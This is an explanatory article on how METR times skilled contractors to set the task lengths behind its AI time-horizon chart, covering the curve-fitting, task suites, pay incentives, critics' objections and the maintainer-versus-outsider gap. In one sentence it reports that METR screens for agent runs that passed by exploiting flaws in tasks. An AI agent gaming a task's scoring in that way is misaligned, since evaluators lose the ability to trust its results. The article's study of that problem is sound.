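# Measuring human completion times as baselines for AI agent tasks

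## What human completion times are used for

A human completion time is how long a skilled person needs to finish a task. Evaluators use these times to grade the difficulty of tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as a command line, and work through many steps without help. An agent that can only fix bugs that take a programmer five minutes ranks below one that can finish a project that takes a programmer eight hours. The best-known results come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Since March 2025, it has published a chart of the length of task that successive models can complete, measured in human working time.

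Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the chart in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because models reach the top of ordinary benchmarks within a year or two, and scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Human completion time let them place all the models on one scale, from GPT-2 (2019) at 2 seconds to o3 (2025) at about 110 minutes. They also extrapolated the trend, which would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Such forecasts depend on a few hundred timed human attempts, and on estimates for tasks where METR had no successful timed attempt.

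### One task, from the stopwatch to the chart

In munge_data, one of METR's tasks, a programmer writes a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The programmer has to infer the conversion rules from example files. METR recorded the task's length as 56 minutes.

To measure how long a task takes a human, METR pays a professional, called a baseliner, to complete it in a timed attempt, called a baseline. The baseliner works in the same computing environment as the agents, generally with the same instructions, and earns bonuses for success and speed. A program scores the result, and the attempt counts as a success if the score reaches a threshold METR has set for the task. METR records the time of each successful attempt and averages the times if several people succeed. The resulting time is called the task length.

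Then the agents take their turn. Each one attempts munge_data six to eight times, and METR marks every run as a pass or a failure. It does the same for the rest of the tasks, from questions that take seconds to projects that take days, which yields a success rate for each agent at each task length. Success rates fall as human time rises, and fairly regularly: in the data of Kwa and colleagues, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rate. METR summarises each agent's results with a curve:

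p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task, and t is the task length, meaning the human completion time. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, which is near 0 for large negative numbers, 0.5 for zero, and near 1 for large positive numbers. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the difference of logarithms is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success. This is the agent's 50% time horizon, or simply its time horizon. The slope β determines how sharply p falls around that point.

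METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks. METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so sixteen variants of one puzzle count as four tasks. METR then plots h on a logarithmic axis against each model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time, which is the calendar time it takes for the time horizon of the best models to double.

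An invented example shows how t is used. Suppose β is 1, so the formula reduces to p = h/(h + t), and an agent passes two thirds of its runs on tasks like munge_data, where t is 56 minutes. Then h must be 112 minutes, since 112/(112 + 56) is two thirds. On the same curve, the agent has a 20% chance of passing a 448-minute task and an 80% chance of passing a 28-minute one. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 28 minutes. In general, the 80% time horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

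If METR had hired slower people and recorded 168 minutes for these tasks, the same agent would still pass two thirds of its runs, but h would be 336 minutes. Its horizon would rise from under two hours to more than five and a half. In the real calculation, one slow baseliner matters much less because METR fits the curve to more than two hundred tasks. But if all the baseliners were slower by the same factor, h would rise by that factor.

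### Human hours and machine hours

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the agent's own running time is not part of the formula. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the current chart, rejects the common interpretation that an agent with a two-hour time horizon can work unattended for two hours.

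An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Separate jobs also do not add up to a longer task. METR, for example, counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

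Kwa and colleagues at METR use human completion time as a proxy for task difficulty. They could instead have used item response theory, the standard statistical method in educational testing, which infers the difficulty of each question from who gets it right and also works on agents. But it produces abstract ability scores that must then be translated into something meaningful, and one agent's score can depend on which other agents took the test. Using human time requires assuming that equal ratios of human time correspond to equal increases in difficulty for an AI.

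Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the relation between human time and difficulty for AIs from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Over most of the range, the relation was close to what METR assumes. Between 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, so human time is a poor predictor of how difficult those tasks are for an AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time has this limitation as a measure of difficulty even when it is recorded perfectly.

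### The task suites

The 2025 paper drew on three collections of tasks. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of single steps, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes about 3 seconds. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. Munge_data is one of its mid-length tasks; a shorter one is fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and a longer one is greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning research problems. Its designers set a fixed time of eight hours instead of measuring how long people took to finish. Baseliners tried to reach the best score they could in that time, and the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours became the pass mark for agents.

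In January 2026, METR replaced this collection with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). A later METR note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026), describes the new collection's composition.

| Suite | Human time per task | Tasks in the 2025 paper | Tasks in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

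The revision changed some human times as well as the list of tasks. According to the release announcement (METR, 2026), METR gave new times to 26 of the tasks it kept. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. METR attributes the difference to the mix of tasks, which made older models look weaker and some recent ones stronger.

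Even so, the suite soon ran short of hard tasks. By May 2026, METR's results page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper had put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

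### What "how long it takes a person" leaves open

The 56-minute human completion time for munge_data is partly a result of decisions about people, so, unlike file size, it isn't a property of the task alone.

Measuring a human completion time requires deciding who will do the task and what they will know beforehand. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees rely on but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack, such as past bugs in the same program or the organisation's priorities. A maintainer, meaning a developer who regularly works on a codebase and reviews changes to it, may need only minutes for a repair that takes an equally able outsider more than an hour. METR's baseliners are outsiders, and METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Completing such a task is considerably less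 impressive than completing one that takes the person who wrote the code two hours.

Failed attempts pose a different problem because METR averages only the successful ones. If a baseliner struggled with munge_data for three hours and gave up, those hours would not count toward t. Where nobody succeeds, or nobody tries, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes after consulting an expert, and the formula treats that estimate exactly as it treats a measured time. This matters most for the longest tasks, since only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more have measured times.

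The kind of average also matters. Suppose three people finish a task in 20, 40 and 220 minutes. The ordinary mean is 93 minutes, which is not close to any of their times and comes mostly from the slowest. METR uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back, giving 56 minutes here. It does this because completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Taking twice the typical time is then about as common as taking half of it, and a few people take very long. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the success of AI models better than the ordinary mean did.

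Whatever choices are made, the recorded task length t will be wrong to some degree, through both random and systematic error. Random error scatters the recorded lengths around the true ones independently from task to task. For example, one task may get a fast baseliner, while on another the baseliner loses half an hour to a misread instruction. Across many tasks, such errors partly cancel. Systematic error pushes many lengths in the same direction, for example when every baseliner lacks context that the intended reader of the chart takes for granted. Adding more tasks of the same sort doesn't remove it. Systematic error may multiply all the lengths by the same factor, or it may grow or shrink with the length of the task.

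METR's standard calculation treats each human completion time t as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran it with the uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant tried. Doubling times are less sensitive because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies the horizons of old and new models by that factor. The reanalysis could not test whether METR's stronger baseliners ended up with its harder tasks, which would break this pattern.

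## Recruiting, paying and timing the baseliners

The human times in METR's 2025 paper come from just over 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues collected 249 of them for SWAA, where a question takes seconds, and drew the other 558 from HCAST and RE-Bench. Those 558 therefore took almost all the hours, averaging about four and a half hours each. METR had human baselines for 148 of 169 tasks, excluding one of the seven RE-Bench tasks from the count. The other 21 tasks, all from HCAST, have estimated times.

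The paper's appendix gives a lower total of about 460 attempts for HCAST alone, which implies roughly a hundred attempts on RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes alongside both totals, presumably because RE-Bench baseliners had no target score to reach, so their attempts add no successes. The HCAST paper reports 563 attempts by 140 people, but that figure covers the whole HCAST suite, and the 2025 paper used only about half of it. The 286 successes average slightly fewer than four per task across the 76 HCAST tasks that have baselines.

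### Who the baseliners are

METR looks for baseliners who might plausibly do the work and have a reasonable amount of expertise in it. David Rein, a METR researcher and lead author of the HCAST paper, argued in an AXRP podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that timing people picked at random would not be very useful because they don't do such tasks in real life.

The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, the software engineers somewhat more than the others, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to the HCAST paper, as quoted in Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 2026), they generally had either worked in their field for over three years or graduated from a top-100 university, so a recent graduate with little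 experience could qualify.

According to the same paper, METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. It also advertised on the job board of Effective Altruism New Zealand. The notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, was open to remote workers anywhere in the world and required no formal credentials. METR judged applicants' skill by their results on a paid sample task, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. The people it hired were to complete at least 16 hours of baselines by the end of January, on their own schedule.

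The HCAST paper says that baseliners sometimes received tasks only loosely related to their expertise, and Kwa and colleagues list insufficient expertise among the reasons people failed. Loose matching makes recorded times longer, since a security specialist will usually need more time than a machine-learning engineer to repair a training script. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to check whether it gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest.

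### How a timed attempt works

Each HCAST task consists of instructions, some starting files and a scoring program. The instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. Baseliners work in Vivaria, the platform METR built for running agents, and can solve every task by editing text and typing commands. METR asks baseliners to finish as quickly as possible and gives them a target score, which is also the pass mark for agents.

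Baseliners may use the internet but not language models. They can take a break whenever they like, and the clock stops while they do. METR records their screens and audio so that its staff can manually check for cheating. Before calculating task lengths, it discards attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. METR also checks for agent runs that obtained a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task, first with automatic flags and then with several human reviewers.

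People and agents no longer work on the same platform. In January 2026, METR moved its agent evaluations from Vivaria to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, but kept most of its existing human times. METR ran three models on the new task suite on both platforms and found very similar time horizons. The switch is therefore unlikely to have caused large errors in the agents' results, although the test included no new human attempts.

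RE-Bench used the same pool of contractors and the same incentives, but it fixed the time at eight hours and let the score vary. In one task, baseliners received a script that fine-tunes a language model and had to make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. A faster engineer gets further in the eight hours and so raises the average score that serves as the pass mark, but the recorded task length stays at eight hours.

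RE-Bench also allowed AI tools. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores, which would make the pass mark harder to reach and shorten agents' time horizons. The size of the effect depends on the tools. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. RE-Bench dates from 2024, so its pass marks reflect what people could do with the AI tools of that time.

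METR timed the SWAA questions differently because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. That hardly matters for an hour-long task, but it would make up most of the measured time for a question that takes two seconds. METR therefore built a web application for SWAA and had its own employees answer the questions. The timer starts once they have read the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer, so it covers only reading the question and responding.

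Some SWAA questions are multiple choice, such as which file is most likely to contain a password. Four people answered each of these and had only one try, which prevented random guessing. Where people had to supply a missing word of code or the answer to a sum, METR collected three baselines per question and let them retry until they answered correctly or skipped the question. METR began with 71 questions and dropped those that more than one baseliner failed, which left 66.

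| | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseliners | Outside contractors | Outside contractors from the same pool | METR employees |
| Goal | Reach a target score quickly | Get the best score in eight hours | Answer one question |
| Rules | Internet allowed, language models forbidden | AI tools allowed | One try at multiple-choice questions, repeated tries at the others |
| Clock | Includes reading the instructions and submitting, excludes breaks | Eight-hour limit | From the end of the general instructions to the answer |
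| Attempts in the 2025 paper | About 460, of which 286 successful | About 100 | 249, of which 236 successful |
| Task length | Geometric mean of successful times | Eight hours for every task | Geometric mean of successful times |

A minute as measured for HCAST is therefore not quite equivalent to a minute as measured for SWAA. Kwa and colleagues observed a jump in agents' success rates between the SWAA questions, which take less than a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. The change in timing method may have contributed, but the tasks also change from answering single questions to working in a computing environment.

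### What baseliners spend their time on

METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

For a task recorded at 10 minutes, that means between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes of overhead, so the work itself could take as little as 2.5 minutes. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the times for short tasks may be hard to interpret, because this overhead is unrelated to the difficulty of the work. The same 7.5 minutes would be less than 2% of an eight-hour task. Overhead therefore inflates short times proportionally far more than long ones, which matters for both the trend and individual horizons.

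The reviewers also found that baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge, but even a competent programmer has to look up commands used only a few times a year. Whether this time counts as an error depends on whom the baseline is meant to represent. A freelancer hired for the job would also need to look these things up, but someone who does that kind of work every week would not. Agents rarely need to look things up, which METR gives as one reason they finish tasks faster than people.

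Witkin cites both findings as strong evidence that METR's times are inflated. The evidence is convincing for the short tasks. For the long ones, the review supports only the narrower conclusion that a specialist who had recently done similar work would have been faster. Fifty recordings are also a small sample, about a tenth of the HCAST attempts, and Kwa and colleagues describe the review as a small survey meant to give a sense of how people spent their time.

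### Does hourly pay slow people down?

METR paid its HCAST baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. Witkin considers hourly pay a basic mistake, because it rewards baseliners for taking longer, and METR is trying to measure how long they take. In Witkin's view, the bonuses don't fix the problem, because only the fastest baseliner on each task gets a speed bonus, so the average baseliner would still earn more by working slowly.

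The job notice gives the formula, so we can check this. Baseliners earned $100 an hour. Those who completed the task also received $50 for each hour of the average time baseliners took, and the fastest received another $100 for each hour of that average. (On tasks with a continuous score, the second bonus went to the highest scorer instead.) Suppose the average is four hours, ignoring the small effect of any one person's time.

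| Result | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Total | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 3 hours, fastest | $300 | $600 | $900 | $300 |
| Succeeds in 5 hours, not fastest | $500 | $200 | $700 | $140 |
| Succeeds in 6 hours, not fastest | $600 | $200 | $800 | $133 |

Baseliners gain from deliberate slowness only if they have no other task to go to or would rather not start one. As Witkin points out, someone with no chance of being fastest earns another $100 by stretching five hours to six. A slow finish also raises the average used to calculate the bonuses. But a baseliner who spends the sixth hour on a new task earns the same $100 and has a chance of two more bonuses.

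Baseliners were also more likely to win the speed bonus than Witkin suggests. With fewer than four successes per task, more than a quarter of successful attempts would have been the fastest on their task. The small number of baselines, which Witkin criticises separately, therefore strengthened the incentive to hurry.

The baseliners' known behaviour also suggests that they had other work to go to. Kwa and colleagues report that the pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more, which is the opposite of stalling. Neither of the findings they report from the 50 recordings is about people dragging out their work. A moderate slowdown is still possible, because someone working at 90% of full speed would be hard to spot on a recording. A direct test would be to pay a second group a fixed fee for the same tasks and compare the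 times.

### Small samples from one network

Witkin's other main objection is that the sample of baseliners can't support claims about how long tasks take software engineers in general, let alone "humans", the word METR used when it publicised the results. The baseliners came mostly from METR's own professional circle, and Witkin estimates that there were only about three per task. The same people also appear repeatedly, since 140 people made 563 attempts.

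The figures Witkin quotes from the HCAST paper are consistent with those Kwa and colleagues give, although the average number of successes per task is closer to four than three. The job notice shows that METR recruited beyond its personal contacts, but not far beyond them. It was posted on an effective altruism job board, and many people in that movement worry about risks from AI, so a notice there reaches people much like those METR already knew.

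It is less clear which way this biases the times. People from top-100 universities who passed a skill test are probably faster than the average software engineer, which would make METR's times too short for engineers in general. Loose matching between people and tasks lengthens the times, and so does hourly pay if it has any effect. Witkin expects a larger random sample to include more people with the right expertise and so to finish the long tasks much sooner. That would follow if the sample were drawn from specialists in each task, but a random sample of all software engineers would include few people who can write fast code for graphics processors, as one of the eight-hour tasks requires.

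Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the agents' runs, with each task length held fixed. Witkin argues that proper intervals for the baselines would be impossible to calculate, because the sample is biased and many attempts come from the same person. Statisticians have standard methods for handling repeated measurements of the same people. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which includes the uncertainty in the human times, widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. No calculation of this kind can correct for bias in whom METR recruited, so that part of the objection stands.

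METR had not commented on the essay by the time it appeared. The closest thing to a reply is a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026), which one of the 2025 paper's main authors published on 22 January. It responds to criticism in general and doesn't mention Witkin. The note's author agrees that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, and that the tasks with baselines have few baselines each. The author thinks different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but that METR's choices were reasonable and applying them consistently mattered most.

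According to the note, making and baselining tasks was so expensive that the team did only the work needed to establish the main result, the rate of growth over several years. The note argues that a handful of baselines per task is enough for that purpose, because the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000 and random errors in the human times had little effect on the trend. This defense answers Witkin's point about sample size better than the point about recruitment, since a larger sample from the same network would have the same bias.

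Kwa and colleagues caution that a time horizon is always relative to the skill and context of the baseliners. The data can support a claim that a task takes two hours for a skilled contractor of the kind METR hires, but not that it takes two hours for humans in general.

### The cost of baselines, and why long tasks are harder

Rein told AXRP that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. The published figures suggest the upper part of that range. At $50 to $100 an hour, the 2,529 hours in the 2025 paper, which include RE-Bench, would cost about $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses and staff time. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, says the incomplete set of baselines in HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to obtain.

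Few of METR's tasks heavily penalize a single mistake, as a chess game or a live financial system might, partly because such tasks would make baselining more expensive. When one mistake can ruin six hours of work, METR has to pay for more attempts to get the same number of successes.

Long tasks are more expensive to baseline. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Rein said that for longer tasks METR needs people with more specialised expertise, who charge more, and that attempts fail more often. In the 2025 paper, often fewer than half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

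If half of the attempts at a week-long (40-hour) task succeed, METR needs about six attempts to get three successful times. If the people who fail also work the full 40 hours, the six attempts take 240 hours and cost $24,000 at $100 an hour, before any bonus. Eleven such tasks would take more hours than all the baselines in the 2025 paper combined.

METR's measurement of human completion times has not kept up with the growth in task length. Its original suite had measured times for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more (43%), but its January 2026 suite had them for only five of 31 (16%). The share fell just as the best models began to succeed at tasks of this length.

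*You're gonna need a bigger boat* calls the shortage of long tasks an easy problem, since METR has the money to add more. A METR researcher replied in the comments that long tasks are hard to make for reasons other than money. METR had built a set with the research group Epoch AI, but those tasks turned out to be less representative than METR's existing ones, and models seem to have solved some of them before the set was finished. The commenter who described the researcher-years added that most work lasting more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. It depends on colleagues, managers' decisions and knowledge of earlier work, which METR can't easily give a contractor along with the instructions.

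Timing also becomes less exact when an attempt lasts several days. The clock stops when baseliners take a break, but they may keep thinking about the problem overnight and return with a solution. The recorded time leaves out this part of the work. The omission can hardly matter in a 20-minute attempt, but it can add up over a week because the baseliner has several nights to think.

Finally, it's becoming harder to find people who will work without AI. Joel Becker of METR described the problem on the podcast Latent Space when discussing a METR study that randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Developers have become less willing to submit tasks that they might have to do without it. They also now often work on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each one took. The same reluctance makes it harder to recruit baseliners for HCAST, which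 bans language models, and those who still accept the ban may not be typical of their profession. If engineers also lose practice at working unaided, a task baselined today would get a longer time than it would have in 2024, and METR's new long tasks would be on a different scale from its old ones.

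## Familiarity with the codebase

METR's baseliners usually see a task's code for the first time when the clock starts, so they lack a maintainer's context. When Kwa and colleagues compared outsiders with maintainers on issues from one of METR's own projects, the outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long.

### What a maintainer already knows

Software teams keep a project's code in a repository, along with a list of problems they want solved, called issues. A developer who has solved an issue submits the proposed code change as a pull request. A maintainer reviews it, asks for corrections if necessary, and merges it into the main version.

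One issue in a METR repository has a short title and a single sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." Bootstrapping is the repeated resampling that METR uses to calculate confidence intervals. A maintainer would probably know which file does the resampling, which weights the sentence refers to and which later steps depend on the result. An outside expert has to find all this out before writing any code, and may also have to learn the project's tools, such as DVC, a program that tracks data files and reruns the calculations that depend on them.

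Experience with past bugs also helps. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer who guesses a bug's cause from earlier bugs in the same package, then finds the faulty code quickly because it is familiar. The maintainer also knows the organisation's priorities, and so knows whether to apply a quick patch or make a more thorough repair. An outsider may guess wrong about which is needed and write working code that the team doesn't want.

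Reviewers' standards are the hardest of these things to look up. When METR had people grade pull requests by hand, maintainers' grades agreed closely with each other (correlations of 88–91%), while contractors' grades agreed much less (50–60%). Contractors also took an average of 8 minutes per submission, compared with 3.5 for maintainers. Even maintainers apply their standards unevenly. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

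### METR's experiment on its own repository

For the 2025 paper, METR took five recent issues from an internal repository of analysis code. The issues were real work for METR's staff, and the AI models could not have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so METR split it, making six tasks. It recorded how long maintainers took to solve them and hired outside baseliners to attempt them too. It also ran three models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) between five and twelve times on each task.

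Maintainers graded the solutions as they would any pull request. METR requires that a program be able to check solutions to its normal tasks, but it did not require this here. A solution scored 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if it had small flaws but was good enough to merge, and 1 if maintainers could merge it as it stood.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Outsider's time | Outsider's score | Ratio of times | GPT-4o's average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's | o1's |
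|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | none | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (on a variant) | 1 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

In issue 1, one step of the analysis crashed with an error message because it could not find where to save a plot. Issue 8 was the sentence about bootstrapping. Issue 11 was a request for simple comments in ten Python files. It was the easiest issue for the maintainers, but the outsider took more than an hour and a half, and the models failed it in about thirty attempts.

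There are only four pairs of times, and some are less reliable than others. On issue 8, the outsider's solution wasn't fit to merge. Under its usual rule, METR would discard that attempt, and finishing the job properly would have taken longer than 113 minutes, so the true ratio is higher than 5.7. On the second part of issue 9, the outsider worked on a slightly different version of the task. The maintainers' times also look rounded to the nearest five minutes, which can change the ratio a great deal for a task as short as issue 1, recorded at five minutes. If issue 1 really took a maintainer three minutes, the ratio is 27, and if it took seven, the ratio is 12.

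Differences in skill may also explain part of the gap. In an online comment on the paper, Albanie notes that METR presumably selects its employees for being good at this kind of work, so they might have been faster than the contractors on an unfamiliar repository too. The contractors also spent some time reading instructions and working out how to submit, but this explains little of the gap. METR's review of recordings suggests that this took at most 7.5 minutes for a ten-minute task, and subtracting that from the outsider's time on issue 1 still leaves a ratio of about 15. It is therefore hard to doubt that the gap is large for small jobs in this repository, though its exact size is uncertain. The experiment has no outsider's time for the one issue that took a maintainer several hours.

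### A multiple or a fixed cost

METR reports the gap as a ratio, but Albanie's explanation of the gap suggests that the same ratio may not apply to longer tasks. Maintainers learned the codebase long ago and use that knowledge on many tasks, whereas contractors have to learn it during the task. The number of extra minutes may therefore be more informative than the ratio. The contractors needed 76, 64 and 88 extra minutes on the three five-minute issues, and at least 93 on the 20-minute one. A fixed addition of about 80 minutes fits these figures at least as well as a fixed ratio does.

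The two descriptions give very different estimates for long tasks. If a job takes a maintainer eight hours and unfamiliarity adds a fixed 80 minutes, an outsider would need nine hours and 20 minutes. If unfamiliarity instead multiplies the maintainer's time by 12, the geometric mean of the four ratios, the outsider would need 96 hours. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because a bigger job involves more code to learn, but a newcomer needs to learn each part only once.

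Onboarding, the period in which new employees learn their job, shows how much time familiarization can take in total. According to Kwa and colleagues, junior software engineers often need weeks before they contribute anything of economic value. They cite a human-resources article according to which onboarding takes from a few weeks to more than a year, although employees often become useful midway through. These figures include time spent learning about colleagues and procedures as well as code, so they are an upper limit on the time a contractor needs to learn what a single task requires.

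They also imply that the difference between outsiders and maintainers shrinks for very long tasks. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their forecast target partly because new hires begin to finish onboarding around then. An outsider who spends a month on a project will know the code fairly well by the end. By the same reasoning, an AI that could do a month's work could learn the context it needed along the way.

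### Why the agents' results fitted the outsiders' times

Kwa and colleagues found that the outsiders' times predicted the agents' success on these issues reasonably well and that the maintainers' times did not. The table shows the size of the difference by applying the simplified formula from the munge_data example, h/(h + t), to the four issues that have both times, using the paper's horizons for the three models. The formula's slope of 1 is realistic, since METR found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

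| Agent | Time horizon | Predicted success, maintainers' times | Predicted success, outsiders' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 min | 79% | 25% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 39 min | 83% | 31% | 0.43 |

The scores include partial credit, so they aren't exactly success rates, but every agent's score is much closer to the prediction from the outsiders' times than to the one from the maintainers' times. The results on issue 10 fit this pattern. Based on a maintainer's time of 20 minutes, o1 should have solved it about two times in three, but no model scored above zero.

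The match is weaker for individual issues. On issue 1 and the second part of issue 9, o1 scored 0.875 and 0.85, close to the 89% predicted from the maintainers' time of five minutes. On issues 8 and 11 it scored 0, which is lower than predicted from either set of times. The outsiders' times are the better predictor overall because the average score they predict is closer to the actual one. Outsiders also took less time on the two issues that o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could often solve (69 and 81 minutes) than on the two they could not (93 and 113 minutes). Maintainers took five minutes on both the easiest issue for those models and one of the hardest. This weak relationship is partly to be expected with times as short as the maintainers', since Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human times between 2 and 30 minutes are a poor guide to difficulty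 for AIs even on METR's own tasks.

The agents and the outsiders struggled with different things. Kwa and colleagues report that the baseliners often didn't know the tools and techniques the code relied on, and had to find out what DVC was or remind themselves what bootstrapping meant. The models consistently showed this knowledge, but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. So the outsider's 81 minutes include time spent looking up things the agent didn't need to, and don't reflect the agent's trouble with context. The two handicaps were of similar size, but that may be a coincidence of this repository and of models from 2024. A model that was much better at finding its way around a large codebase would have neither handicap, so it would do better than outsiders' times predict.

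The way METR graded the work may also have contributed. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, taken from METR's earlier trial with experienced developers. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the tests that came with the human solution in 38% of runs. For a model with a horizon of about an hour, the same formula predicts 43% from the maintainers' times, which is close to the observed rate. Multiplying those times by twelve would have lowered the prediction to 6%.

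But when METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, none were ready to merge. Each had at least three of the five kinds of problem the reviewers looked for, such as missing tests, missing documentation and wrong formatting. By this standard, the maintainers' times again made the agent look far more capable than it was.

The internal experiment therefore differed from METR's normal tasks in two ways: the code needed more context, and people graded the solutions instead of a program. Both differences make an agent look worse than one would expect from a maintainer's completion time. The open-source result indicates that the stricter grading could account for a good part of the mismatch, but those two projects are also unusually well documented and their developers discuss their work in public, so outsiders have less to discover. METR could separate the two effects by having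 both people and a program grade the same solutions to its internal issues.

### What an eight-hour horizon means to an employer

Issue 1 is a five-minute task if the reference person is a maintainer and an 81-minute task if it is an outsider. Annotators for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified are told to imagine an engineer with a few hours' experience of the codebase, who would presumably take a time between these two. The choice of reference person doesn't change the work or the agent's chance of doing it. If outsiders took 12 times as long as maintainers on every task, and METR replaced outsiders' times with maintainers' times throughout, an eight-hour horizon would become a 40-minute horizon.

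Correcting METR's published horizons in this way would be a mistake, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little context. A self-contained exercise such as munge_data has no maintainers who could do it in a twelfth of the time. METR does say that its task lengths probably overstate how long experts take, since professionals doing similar work in their own jobs have much more context. But the large ratios come from issues in a working codebase, and they matter when an employer applies a horizon measured on METR's tasks to its own code.

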